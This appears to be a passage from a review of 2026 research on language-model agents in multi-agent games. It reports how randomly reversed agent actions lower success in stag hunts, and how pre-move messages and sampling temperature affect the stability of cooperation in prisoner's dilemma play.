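Random errors can also reduce payoffs when agents do not change their choices in response. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested seven language models in stag hunts that succeeded only if enough agents hunted stag. The researchers picked some agents at random and reversed every action those agents chose. The reversed actions counted towards the result, and the other agents saw them without knowing they had been reversed.

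In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds when the researchers reversed one agent's actions, and in 12% when they reversed four agents' actions. With four agents reversed, the models' original choices would still have succeeded in 78% of rounds. Most of the decline therefore came directly from the reversals, and a smaller part came from agents losing confidence and choosing hare.

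These reversals were permanent for the chosen agents, so they were much more severe than occasional exploration. If each of the five agents instead hunted hare by mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of hunts would fail. In El Mir and colleagues' game, where all four agents must hunt stag, the same error rate would make 34% of hunts fail. Agents can therefore tolerate more exploration when a few deviations don't break a deal.

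Communication can make repeated play steadier without lowering the models' sampling temperature. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma at a temperature of 0.8. In some games, each model sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every move. They measured how far the average rate of cooperation strayed from a smooth trend. Messages reduced these fluctuations in 20 of 24 combinations of model and scenario, and 17 of the reductions were statistically significant.

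The effect depended on the kind of message and the number of agents. In random networks of 50 agents, two of the four models were less steady with one-word messages than with no messages.

Lowering the temperature to zero did not always make play steady. Without messages, two of the models still fluctuated sharply in nearly every scenario, while the other two did not fluctuate. Messages eliminated or greatly reduced these fluctuations, but in one scenario caused the other two models to fluctuate. Some of the instability therefore came from how the models responded to the game and to each other, so reducing sampling noise would not remove it. Steadier play was not necessarily more profitable, since two agents can steadily defect in every round.
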